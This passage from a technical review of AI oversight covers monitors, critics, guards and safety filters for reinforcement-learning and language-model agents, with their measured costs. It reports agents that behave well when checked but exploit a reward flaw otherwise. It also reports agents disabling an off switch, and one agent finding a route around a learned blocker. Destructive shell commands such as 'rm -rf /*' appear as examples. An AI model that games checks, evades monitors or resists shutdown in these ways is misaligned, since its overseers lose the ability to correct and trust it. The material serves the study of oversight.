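| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

The supervisor overrides Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa in 90% of episodes. Ordinary Sarsa mostly avoids the supervisor by staying in the simulation. Evolution strategies behaves well when checked and exploits the flaw in reality, so the supervisor never overrides it. It looks like the best of the four agents on override rate and reward, the two measures an analyst would probably use. An agent that always completed the task honestly would also have no overrides but earn only 1.8. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and the repaired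 Sarsa are preferable because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious.

Ignoring overrides also has a drawback. Langlois and Everitt tested the same algorithms in two grid worlds. In one, the agent could disable its off switch. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which it often moved at random. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch but avoided the whisky. The first two algorithms ignored changes to their actions whether a supervisor or the whisky caused them, and the other two took both kinds of change into account.

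A falling override rate during training is therefore ambiguous. Researchers can resolve the ambiguity in a grid world because they can read the agent's whole policy and know every way it could cheat. Langlois and Everitt, for example, built the flaw in the reward themselves. In an open-ended task, nobody has a complete list of such flaws.

### Counting human effort

When the overseer is a person, researchers also have to count the person's time. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent learn three Atari video games and block every action that would cause a "catastrophe", such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. After about four and a half hours, a program trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking. In Pong and Space Invaders, the overseen agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play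 well, while agents without an overseer caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

*C* = *t* × ρ × *N*,

where *t* is the time a person needs to judge one observation, *N* is the number of examples of catastrophes the program needs, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid most catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. Starting with such an agent, the same training would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, they projected at least a year.

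The formula implies that the safer an agent already is, the more human time it takes to collect examples of its remaining mistakes. To reduce this time, Saunders and colleagues suggest seeking out catastrophes and calling on the overseer only when danger is near or the situation is new.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, developed a robot that asks for help in this way. It hands over control when a situation is unfamiliar or when it estimates that it is likely to fail. The user sets a budget, such as requests at 1% of steps, and the robot sets its thresholds from past situations to match. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person as

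*B* = *C* × (*L* + *I*),

where *C* is now the number of times the person has to take over, *L* is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and *I* is the number of actions the person takes each time. They compared four methods on a simulated robot that had to pick up a ring and put it over a peg. SafeDAgger asks for help when it predicts that the person would act differently. LazyDAgger does the same but leaves the person in control for longer. With HG-DAgger, the person watches constantly and decides when to step in. The table applies the formula to their training results for two values of *L*, measured in time steps.

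| Method | Takeovers per run | Human actions per run | Burden if *L* = 10 | Burden if *L* = 100 | Later success without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 52 | 132 | 73% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 28 | 159 | 48% |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 59 | 409 | 24% |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 35 | 169 | 57% |

ThriftyDAgger has the fewest takeovers but the most human actions, so its ranking depends on how disruptive a switch is. It is less of a burden than LazyDAgger only if each switch is as burdensome as more than about 52 steps, and runs last at most 175 steps. It also produced the most capable robot, so the extra human work may prove worthwhile later. The formula understates the burden of HG-DAgger because it leaves out the time the person spends watching.

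Hoque and colleagues measured the disruption more directly in a study with ten people. Each person supervised three simulated robots and played a card-matching game whenever no robot needed help. With ThriftyDAgger, participants found 33.0 pairs of cards on average and the robots completed 9.2 tasks. With LazyDAgger, they found 20.9 pairs and the robots completed 5.1 tasks. With HG-DAgger, participants watched the robots the whole time instead of playing, yet the robots completed only 5.1 tasks. The card game measures disruption better than the number of takeovers does because it shows how much other work the interruptions displaced.

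On a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts without help and HG-DAgger in 10. That difference is too small to show which is better. Both succeeded in every attempt when they had help.

Recent work tries to remove most of the human effort. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that in most systems a person still has to watch the robot, decide when to step in and make the correction. It gives these jobs, and the decision to hand control back, to a second agent that learns alongside the robot. A person can still take over in an emergency. Automating the oversight saves human time, but it makes the overseer's own mistakes harder to notice.

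Saunders and colleagues encountered this problem in Road Runner, a game in which a coyote chases the player. They counted losing a life on the first level as a catastrophe, but the agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the level. The program that had replaced the human overseer blocked the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way, which was to run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the coyote. The program did not detect the danger, and the agent died almost as often as one with no overseer.

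Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and then retrained the program, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20 but not to zero. They could find the failure because the game records every death and they had already defined death as the harm. A robot in a home or an agent working on a company's files can cause harm that nobody has defined and that will therefore go unrecorded.

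## Experiments that correct language model agents during a task

Benchmarks for language model agents mostly avoid the problem of unrecorded failures, because each task has an answer or goal that a program can check. The overseers in this section try to prevent failed tasks rather than dangerous actions, so the benefit and cost of an override can often be measured in the same unit.

### Rescued runs and ruined runs

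Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, gave three agents a critic, a small language model that read each step and estimated the chance that the run would fail. If the estimate was above 60%, the critic intervened in one of two ways. With rollback, it undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again. With a warning, it let the action stand but sent the agent a prediction of failure and a request to reconsider. Each run allowed at most 15 actions and three interventions.

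Every task ran both with and without the critic. These are the results for one agent, Qwen-3-8B, on one set of 100 questions.

| | Fails with critic | Succeeds with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fails alone | 35 | 7 |
| Succeeds alone | 11 | 47 |

The critic rescued 7 of the 42 failing runs, a recovery rate *r* of 17%, and ruined 11 of the 58 successful runs, a disruption rate *d* of 19%. If *p* is the share of runs that fail without the critic, then

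change in success = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*.

In this example, the change is 0.42 × 0.167 − 0.58 × 0.190 = −0.04, so the success rate falls from 58% to 54%. The change is zero when *p* equals *d*/(*r* + *d*), which is 53% here. If *r* and *d* stayed the same, the critic would help only an agent that failed more often than that.

Vasudev and colleagues used three benchmarks. HotPotQA has questions that require facts from several documents, GAIA has harder questions that require web searches and other tools, and ALFWorld simulates household tasks in text. The table shows average success rates.

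| Benchmark | Agent | Alone | With rollback | With warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 13.3% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 8.6% |
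| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 15.3% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

With rollback on HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 lost 26 points and GLM-4.7 lost none. The clearest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B with warnings on ALFWorld. GAIA has only 30 tasks, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more on it. MiniMax-M2.1's loss of more than 30 points on GAIA exceeded that threshold.

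On new tasks from HotPotQA and GAIA, the critic predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. This means that, given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, it rated the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. The critic was not trained on ALFWorld.

### Why an accurate critic can do harm

In every run that the critic ruined, the agent alone would have answered correctly within its first two steps. In one, the agent immediately gave the correct year, 1974, but answered 2004 after three interventions and a long search. In another, an intervention led the agent to search, the search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without giving the answer it had started with. On HotPotQA, the share of MiniMax-M2.1's runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

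Most of the damage came from intervening at all, so choosing better moments would not have solved the problem. In one comparison on HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57% of the time alone, 51% with the critic, and 49% with equally frequent interventions at random moments. Vasudev and colleagues also tried six thresholds between 40% and 90%, and success fell at every one, by 3 to 14 points.

Allowing interventions only after step 5 limited the loss on HotPotQA, with a success rate of 53%. But it also removed the benefit on ALFWorld, where the success rate was 5.8% for the agent alone, 5.8% with late warnings and 4.3% with late rollbacks.

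The effect of the message's wording also varied by agent. Removing the warning text while keeping the rest of the intervention raised Qwen-3-8B's success by 2.3 points and lowered GLM-4.7's by the same amount. Replacing the standard warning with an explanation tailored to the task raised Qwen-3-8B's success by 4.3 points but lowered MiniMax-M2.1's by a further 12.

Even a perfect critic would have improved results only slightly. Vasudev and colleagues estimated its effect by intervening only on runs that fail without help, so *d* is zero and the gain is *p* × *r*. On HotPotQA, this gain was 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. Running each task twice and keeping the better result would gain 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points respectively, but it requires a second full run and a perfect judge of the two results.

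An alarm's accuracy also doesn't measure how well the agent does after the alarm. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, calculate that restarting runs on an alarm with 90% accuracy can lower success by 5 points or raise it by 35. Suppose half of all runs would fail, and the alarm is right about 90% of the failing runs and 90% of the successful ones. It then restarts 45% of all runs correctly and 5% by mistake. If restarted runs never succeed, success falls by 5 points. If 80% of them succeed, 36% of all runs succeed that would have failed and 1% fail that would have succeeded, for a gain of 35 points.

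### What a 50-task pilot can predict

Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring the failure, recovery and disruption rates on 50 to 100 tasks before deploying a critic, and deploying it only if the failure rate is comfortably above break-even. In their 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time alone. The recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%, so the break-even failure rate was 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The model's failure rate was above this, so the formula gives a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. The best method in the pilot, rollback, gained 4.7 points.

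That agreement isn't evidence for the formula, because comparing *p* with the break-even rate on the same runs only checks whether the critic rescued more runs than it ruined. The rescued share of all runs is *p* × *r*, and the ruined share is (1 − *p*) × *d*. Applying the pilot's rates to other tasks turns the formula into a prediction. On the full set of 202 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 94% of the time on its own, so the pilot's rates imply a gain of about 8 points. The actual gain was smaller, between 1.1 and 2.8 points depending on the method.

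One reason is that a pilot contains few examples of whichever outcome is rare. The ALFWorld percentages match 150 pairs of runs in which the agent alone succeeded 16 times, and 9 of those 16 successes became failures with the critic. With so few successes, the true disruption rate could plausibly be from 33% to 77%. That range puts the break-even failure rate between 73% and 87%, before allowing for error in the recovery rate.

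Chance also affects both rates, because an agent with no critic can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. On HotPotQA, a single unaided run by Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57% of the time, and at least one of two runs succeeded 68% of the time. A second run therefore succeeds on about 11 of every 43 failures, which is a "recovery" rate of 26% with no overseer. By symmetry, it fails on about 11 of every 57 successes, a "disruption" rate of 19%. Vasudev and colleagues matched their runs by random seed, which should reduce this noise at least until the first intervention, but the disruption rate in the first table above was also 19%.

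A 50-task pilot would probably reveal a loss of 26 points, and Vasudev and colleagues emphasise using pilots to detect losses this large. A pilot of that size is too small to show whether a critic gains or loses 3 points. In the 100-task example, the critic ruined 11 runs and rescued 7. If rescues and ruins were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time.

Jain and Vedam found the same difficulty in coding tasks. Restarting one model after 16 calls seemed to raise its success rate by 2.29 points, but the whole gain came from a single failed run. Restarting a second model lowered its success rate by 42.29 points. They applied a strict statistical test to 103 comparisons between restarting and continuing, and none provided enough evidence to choose between the two.

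### Trying every option from the same state

Paired runs compare whole tasks, so they can't show whether a particular override was the best choice at that moment. Zhang and colleagues replayed an agent's run up to a chosen point, checked that the replay matched the original, and then tried each option from there: continuing, handing over to a more capable system, and quitting. They scored the results as described earlier, with 1 for success, −1 for failure, 0 for quitting, and small penalties for handovers and steps.

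An overseer's regret is the value of the best option minus the value of the option it chose. For example, if continuing is worth −1.2, handing over 0.8 and quitting 0, then an overseer that quits has a regret of 0.8 and one that lets the agent continue has a regret of 2. Unlike accuracy, which counts all mistakes equally, regret weights each mistake by the value lost.

In the main experiment, agents with 7 to 8 billion parameters did ALFWorld tasks, and a planning program built into the simulation took control after a handover. Zhang and colleagues trained several overseers with the same information about each run and the same learning method, varying only what each one learned to predict.

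| What the overseer learned to predict | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent would fail if it continued | 0.513 |
| The value of continuing | 0.451 |
| The intervention advantage of a handover | 0.152 |
| Whether a handover would succeed | 0.124 |
| The value of a handover | 0.094 |
| The values of continuing and of a handover, separately | 0.069 |

The intervention advantage did slightly worse than the value of a handover because the difference between the values of continuing and handing over isn't enough to determine when to quit. The advantage is zero if both values are 0.9 and also if both are −1, but the overseer should quit in the second case.

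Recalibrating the failure score can't close the gap. Recalibration makes a predicted risk of 80% come true 80% of the time, but it normally keeps states in the same order. Any group of states above a threshold before recalibration is then also above some threshold afterwards. Where the failure score was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of states and quitting was best in 48%, and the two kinds of state were mixed throughout the scale. In a related test with the agents' own confidence scores, recalibration cut the average calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left regret at 0.318.

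The planner could finish most of the tasks it took over. When Zhang and colleagues let it act for only two steps before the run ended, the overseer that predicted the value of a handover had a regret of 0.316, worse than 0.232 for the one that predicted failure. The overseer that predicted both values still did best, with a regret of 0.106.

They then tested the overseers live on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over after a handover. The overseer that predicted failure handed over 48% of the runs, and 37% of all runs succeeded. The overseer trained on the results of interventions handed over 35%, and 45% of all runs succeeded. Handing over every run gave a success rate of only 40%.

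The benefit was much smaller on two question-answering benchmarks, where the intervention was to have the model check its own answer. Regret fell from 0.423 to 0.394 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On HotPotQA it fell from 0.436 to 0.417, which could be due to chance. To find out why the benefit was small, Zhang and colleagues recalculated the results as if the check always produced the right answer. The benefit on GSM8K rose from 0.028 to 0.127, which suggests that a weak intervention had limited it. On HotPotQA it rose only from 0.043 to 0.052, probably because the failure score already contained most of the information the overseer needed.

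### Stopping a run early

An overseer that only stops runs is the simplest to evaluate, because the experimenter can apply it to recordings of complete runs and see how each stopped run would have ended. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) evaluated one this way, using recordings of a coding agent based on Ministral 3 8B that tried to fix 300 issues from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software problems. They used 180 runs to train the overseer and 120 to test it.

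The overseer uses seven rules to detect signs of trouble, such as at least eight repeated failed actions in the last 50 steps. It keeps a score that starts at 1 and rises by about 6.5% at each step where any rule applies. At every other step the score falls by about 23%, which cancels roughly four increases. The overseer stops the run when the score reaches 100, which takes at least 73 steps.

In the test, the agent alone fixed 22 of the 120 issues. The overseer stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones, and saved 34.46% of the tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes, which largely determine its cost). Chen and colleagues report that "output precision", the success rate among runs that the overseer didn't stop, rose from 18.3% to 21.6%. But the number of fixed issues fell from 22 to 19. Precision rose only because the number of runs counted fell by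 a larger proportion, from 120 to 88.

Stopping without a retry has a recovery rate of zero in the earlier formula, so it can never raise the number of successes. Whether stopping is worthwhile depends on what the team can do with the saved tokens. For each lost fix, the overseer saved as many tokens as about 14 average runs use. The agent normally needed only 5.5 runs per fix, so a team with plenty of similar issues waiting would get more fixes from the saved tokens than it lost. That would not help a team that needed the particular fixes that were lost.

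The rate at which the overseer stops runs that would have succeeded is also uncertain. It stopped 3 of 22 such runs, which is consistent with a true rate between about 5% and 33%, and in the training data it stopped 1 of 34. These mistakes are hard to avoid because a failing run and a successful one can get the same scores. In two of the stopped runs, at least one rule applied at every step, so their scores were identical until the overseer stopped them at step 73. One agent was repeating an edit that kept failing, while the other had already changed the right setting and would have succeeded.

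*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests restarting an agent's run after an alarm stops it. Without intervention, a coding agent based on Qwen3.6-27B fixed 66.6% of issues on SWE-bench Verified. The alarm was meant to stop at most about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. Restarting the stopped runs from scratch gave a success rate of 66.8%. Offering the new run the old run's edits, which it could inspect, apply or ignore, gave 71.8%.

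Vasudev and colleagues argue that recovery and disruption depend mainly on the agent. But in this comparison, with the same agent and alarms, changing only what the new run received raised the gain from 0.2 to 5.2 points.

### Measuring the work an agent makes for its overseer

Success rates leave out the overseer's own effort. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, measured it for agents that ask needless questions. When a user asks such an agent to send the draft addressed to Sam, and there is only one, it asks which draft the user means. A simulated overseer watches some of the tasks and intervenes when the agent makes a mistake. Its burden is

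*B* = (*W* + 2*I*)/*N*,

where *N* is the number of tasks, *W* is the number the overseer watches, and *I* is the number of interventions. Watching a task costs 1, and intervening costs another 2.

The overseer watches each task with a probability of 1 minus a number called trust. Trust starts at 0.5, rises by 0.1 after each watched task without a mistake, up to 0.95, and falls to zero after an intervention. An agent that makes fewer mistakes therefore reduces the burden through both fewer interventions and less watching.

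In the main test, Zavattari and colleagues read the internal activity of Qwen2.5-3B to detect when the model represented a request as clear but was about to ask a question, and then altered that activity so that it acted instead. In three sets of 200 tasks, this reduced the burden by 73%, 91% and 87%. Total failures, including those that the overseer didn't watch, fell from 91 to 24, from 86 to 17 and from 95 to 16. Instructing the agent not to ask unnecessary questions increased the number of interventions in all three sets.

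The failure counts are better evidence than the burden. The overseer watches a partly random set of tasks, and repeating the first simulation with different random choices gave burden reductions ranging from 45% to 95%. Unwatched failures add nothing to the burden, so an overseer that never watched would have zero burden however badly the agent behaved. Two human annotators agreed closely with the simulated overseer about when to intervene, but the study did not test whether people divide their attention as the trust rule assumes.

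### What each design can measure

Paired runs capture everything that follows an override, including chains of further interventions like those that left MiniMax-M2.1 without an answer. But chance differences between the two runs look like effects of the overseer.

Branching compares the options at a single state, which reveals mistakes that cancel out in an average. To measure the effect of chance, Zhang and colleagues repeated the branches five times from 72 ALFWorld states, and the best option changed in only 4.2% of them. The live test was necessary because an agent that continues in the main comparison runs unsupervised to the end, so the measured value excludes any later intervention.

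Branching also needs an environment that researchers can reset to an earlier state. They can reset a simulated kitchen and usually a copy of a code repository, but they cannot undo an email that has reached a customer. Collecting a second branch roughly doubled the time per state on ALFWorld. In a separate test, collecting only a quarter of the extra branches kept 92% of the benefit.

A simulated overseer can process thousands of tasks at almost no cost and without fatigue, so it is useful for comparing versions of an agent. But its estimate of human effort is only as accurate as the assumptions in its formula. None of these experiments measured how long a person took to understand a warning, decide what to do about it and return to other work.

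### How much depends on the price of an intervention

In the live test by Zhang and colleagues, a failure lowers the score by as much as a success raises it. The last column of this table shows the average scores recalculated without the penalty for failure, but with the deductions for handovers and steps.

| Overseer | Success | Failure | Score if failure is −1 | Score if failure is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
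| Never intervenes | 24% | 76% | −0.72 | 0.04 |
| Always hands over | 40% | 60% | −0.39 | 0.21 |
| Quits at the first decision | 0% | 0% | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Predicts failure | 37% | 36% | −0.15 | 0.21 |
| Trained on the results of interventions | 45% | 27% | 0.02 | 0.29 |

Under the original scoring, quitting every task immediately ranks second, only 0.03 points behind the best overseer, but it ranks last when failure carries no penalty. Whether these agents are worth running therefore depends heavily on the size of that penalty.

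The comparison between the two learned overseers is much more robust. The one trained on the results of interventions has more successes, fewer failures and fewer handovers, so it comes out ahead on those three outcomes however they are weighted. Its runs are about one step longer on average, but even with no penalty for failures or handovers, the penalty per step would have to be about 7% of the reward for a success to reverse the result. This recalculation assumes that the overseers would have made the same choices under the new scoring. Zhang and colleagues also varied the costs of intervention and failure in their branching data. Training on the results of interventions was better in all 25 combinations on ALFWorld and in 23 of 25 on ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments.

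The weight given to an intervention matters more when a study has a pass mark. Zavattari and colleagues also retrained part of a model called Phi-4 on the simulated overseer's corrections and required the burden to fall by at least 50%. In one set of 200 tasks, the overseer watched 77 and intervened in 15 before the retraining, and watched 44 and intervened in 5 afterwards. The burden fell from 0.535 to 0.270, or 49.5%, just short of the mark. If an intervention had counted as 3 instead of 2, the burden would have fallen from 0.610 to 0.295, or 51.6%, and the retraining would have met the mark. It would still have failed another test, because the retrained model asked too few of the questions that it should have asked. The fixed weight also treats a needless question the same as a wrong guess about an ambiguous request, although the wrong guess could send a draft to the wrong person.

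Vasudev and colleagues' formula implicitly gives ruined and rescued runs equal and opposite weight, and assigns no penalty to the intervention itself. The figures from the ALFWorld pilot are consistent with 16 rescued runs and 9 ruined ones, a net gain of seven. That gain disappears if a ruined run counts about 1.8 times as much as a rescued one, which could be reasonable if users had come to rely on the tasks that used to work. For robots, *RESCUE* (2026) calculated that stopping and resetting one system was worthwhile only if false alarms occurred in at most 1.01% of successful runs, but the actual rate was 7.25%.

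### Whether the findings hold for stronger agents

Most of these agents are much weaker than the best current ones. Zhang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used agents with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Zavattari and colleagues used models with 2 to 14 billion. Vasudev and colleagues used a critic with only 0.6 billion. Their critics with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better, but the study had only about 4,000 training examples and didn't test a critic as capable as the strongest models. A better critic might give advice worth following, whereas theirs could only signal that something was wrong.

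Larger agents aren't always disrupted less by interventions. MiniMax-M2.1 is much larger than Qwen-3-8B, but its performance fell far more. The restart experiments by Wang and colleagues show that a well-designed intervention can still help more capable agents, in this case ones that fixed between 48% and 67% of issues without help. But when Wang and colleagues reproduced an older method, in which a separate model gives the agent feedback as it works, it improved a weak agent and made a strong one worse.

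This could be common because a stronger agent has fewer failing runs to rescue and more successful runs to ruin. If an agent already succeeds on 95% of its tasks, a critic that rescues half of the failures raises the success rate only if it ruins fewer than about 2.6% of the successes. The disruption rate for Qwen-3-8B was 19% in the 100-task example. Stronger agents may be better at ignoring bad advice, but these experiments don't measure whether their disruption rates fall fast enough. The formula counts only completed tasks, so it doesn't apply to a guard that ruins some runs but prevents a data theft.

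## Tests of safety guards on language model agents

A guard is an overseer that looks for dangerous actions rather than failing runs, so its job is similar to that of a shield or a safety filter. But the formal measures for shields and safety filters depend on assumptions that mostly don't hold when the agent writes shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

### What the formal measures assume

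Measuring permissiveness requires a known set of actions, but a shell accepts any string. There are about 10<sup>198</sup> strings of 100 characters, almost all of them meaningless, so the share that a guard allows does not show how much freedom the agent has. Counting tools instead gives a finite list, but a single tool that runs shell commands can do almost anything.

The measures also assume that the overseer can observe the state. The command `rm -rf $DIR/*` deletes the contents of whichever folder the variable DIR names. If DIR is empty, the command becomes `rm -rf /*`, which tries to delete everything on the machine. A guard that reads only the command's text can't tell these cases apart. A guard could look up the variable, but it couldn't look up whether a colleague still needs the files.

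A third assumption is that there is a written rule exact enough for a program to check. A program can check "never sell the printer" because a sale is a single event, but it can't check "never delete important files" until somebody defines "important".

Shields also need a model of consequences to identify which actions make a violation unavoidable. If an agent runs `./deploy.sh`, the consequences depend on the script's contents and on every server it contacts. A team can first test the script on a copy of the system, but the test won't show how the script affects customers because the copy has none.

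Finally, minimum-change filters need a distance between actions, and the distance between command strings is a poor measure of how much an override changes the outcome. `rm -rf ./build/*` and `rm -rf ./build /*` differ by one space, but the first empties one folder and the second tries to delete everything on the machine. `rm -rf ./build` and `find ./build -delete` look different but delete the same folder.

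Some of these assumptions hold again if the overseer acts at a different point. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes filters that adjust a model's commands just before they reach a machine's motors. The state and the size of a change are both numbers at that final stage, but a coding agent has no equivalent stage.

### Rules that people write for agents

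A rule in *AgentSpec* specifies an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response, which can be to stop, ask the user, run a predefined action, or have the model reconsider. For example, before a household robot pours a liquid, a rule can check whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, and stop the robot if it isn't. An intervention is counted whenever a rule's condition is met.

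The guarantee depends on how well the condition detects the behavior it is meant to catch. One suggested check for file deletion searches a coding agent's code for text such as `os.system("rm")`, so it would miss `find ./build -delete`, which also deletes files.

The developers tested their rules on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. The developers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them, or 17%, to be harmless. All 58 came from four of the 25 risk categories, and in those four categories every flagged program was harmless. In one of them, the programs only unpacked data that they had just defined. Because all the instructions were meant to be risky, the 17% doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary work.

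The tests on a household robot did include safe tasks. The rules stopped every hazardous task, but the share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a loss of about one in every 13 completed tasks.

OpenAI's o1 model sometimes wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow. Given the guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", it banned all pouring, including watering plants. Its rule for protecting configuration files covered only files like those named in its examples.

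### Predicting a violation before it happens

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), also known as Pro2Guard, estimates how likely an agent is to break a rule later. An engineer chooses some yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each combination of facts is a state. A program counts how often recorded runs move from one state to another and turns the counts into probabilities. It then calculates the chance that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if that chance is below a threshold θ.

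The guard can either stop the run or add a warning to the text the model reads. These results are for a household agent based on GPT-4o-mini. The last column is the fall in completed tasks divided by the fall in unsafe runs.

| Guard | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Tasks lost per unsafe run prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | Not applicable |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 0.91 |
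| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 0.95 |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 1.10 |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 1.29 |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 0.44 |

The averages in the last column understate the loss of completed tasks at the strictest setting. Raising θ from 0.7 to 0.9 prevents only 2.6 more unsafe runs per hundred and loses 9.9 more completed tasks, or 3.8 tasks for each unsafe run prevented. At θ = 0.9, at least 87% of stopped-mode runs ended with neither harm nor a finished task. Warnings did better than stopping at θ = 0.5 on both measures, probably because the agent could still find a safe way to finish.

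The formal guarantee is that, with enough recorded runs, the estimated probability is within 0.1 of the true value with 95% confidence. The household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 per task, so their results are evidence that the guard is useful, but the guarantee doesn't apply to them. Even with enough runs, the guarantee assumes that the agent's future depends only on the chosen facts. For a coding agent, those might include whether a backup exists and whether the agent has production access, but harm could come from a fact that nobody listed.

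Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tried the method on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. In one collision scenario, raising θ from 0.3 to 0.7 moved the warning from 12.57 to 38.66 seconds before the crash. But the false alarm rate on safe drives rose from zero to 100%.

### Changing a text as little as possible

Control barrier functions, which keep a robot from getting too close to a wall, can also filter text. Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, used a sentiment classifier to give each text *x* a score *h*(*x*), which is above zero if the text is positive in tone. Before the language model adds a token *t*, the filter checks whether

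*h*(*x* followed by *t*) ≥ γ*h*(*x*),

where γ is between 0 and 1. It sets the probability of every token that fails to zero and rescales the rest. An intervention is a disallowed token.

*Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) proves that removing the disallowed tokens and rescaling the probabilities of the rest is the smallest change that satisfies the constraint, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence equals −ln *Z*, where *Z* is the total probability of the tokens that remain, so it depends on how likely the removed tokens were and not on what they mean. Suppose an agent has written `rm -rf ./build` and has a 1% chance of adding ` /*`. Removing that option prevents a disaster but gives a divergence of only 0.01, while removing a harmless word that had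 a 50% chance, so that the agent uses a synonym, gives 0.69.

The filter guarantees that the classifier scores the text as positive at every step. But the classifier learned from complete texts, and the filter applies it to unfinished ones, so it might block "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" at the third word. Miyaoka and Inoue's remedy is to check several tokens ahead, which takes longer.

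The number of disallowed tokens turned out to be a poor measure of cost. In the 2025 experiments, a filter with γ = 0.2 disallowed 299 tokens per text and scored 0.333 for naturalness, as rated by GPT-5-mini. With γ = 0.4, it disallowed 469 tokens but scored 0.364, close to the unfiltered model's 0.375. Differences this small could be due to chance, since there were only 50 opening phrases. But the filter also works down the list of likely tokens until it finds 30 it can allow, so the count includes tokens the model would almost never have chosen. The count is therefore closer to a measure of how permissive the filter is than of how much it interferes with the model's choices.

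The advantage over simpler filters is also uncertain. In 2024, two barrier filters disallowed 138 and 162 tokens per text, compared with 210 for a plain blacklist. In 2025, the setting equivalent to a blacklist, γ = 0, disallowed 368, fewer than three of the other five settings. Barrier filters also let a text come arbitrarily close to the threshold, where a small classifier error matters. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds a minimum distance from the threshold.

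A later filter limits how many harmless texts it disturbs. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, estimate the chance that the finished response will be safe and remove any token that would bring this chance below a threshold *c*. They prove that the share of safe responses affected is at most

*c*/(1 − *c*) × the average of (1 − *p*)/*p*,

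where *p* is the chance that the unfiltered model answers a given prompt safely, and the average is over safe responses. If *p* is 90% for every prompt, the limit is 1.2% when *c* is 0.1, 11% when *c* is 0.5 and 44% when *c* is 0.8. The proof works because, among responses that end safely, the odds of an unsafe ending don't rise on average, so they seldom climb far.

The formula needs the true probabilities. When only estimates are available, Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold using a separate sample of safe responses, which lets them directly choose a limit on the share of safe responses the filter alters. With a limit of 45%, the filter raised the share of harmless responses on one set of prompts from 84% to 93.5%. An altered response can be just as helpful as the original, and the filter matched or beat other methods on helpfulness at similar levels of safety. Applying the method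 to shell commands would require the probability that a command ends in harm, which is much harder to learn than whether a paragraph is offensive.

### Steering to a safe alternative

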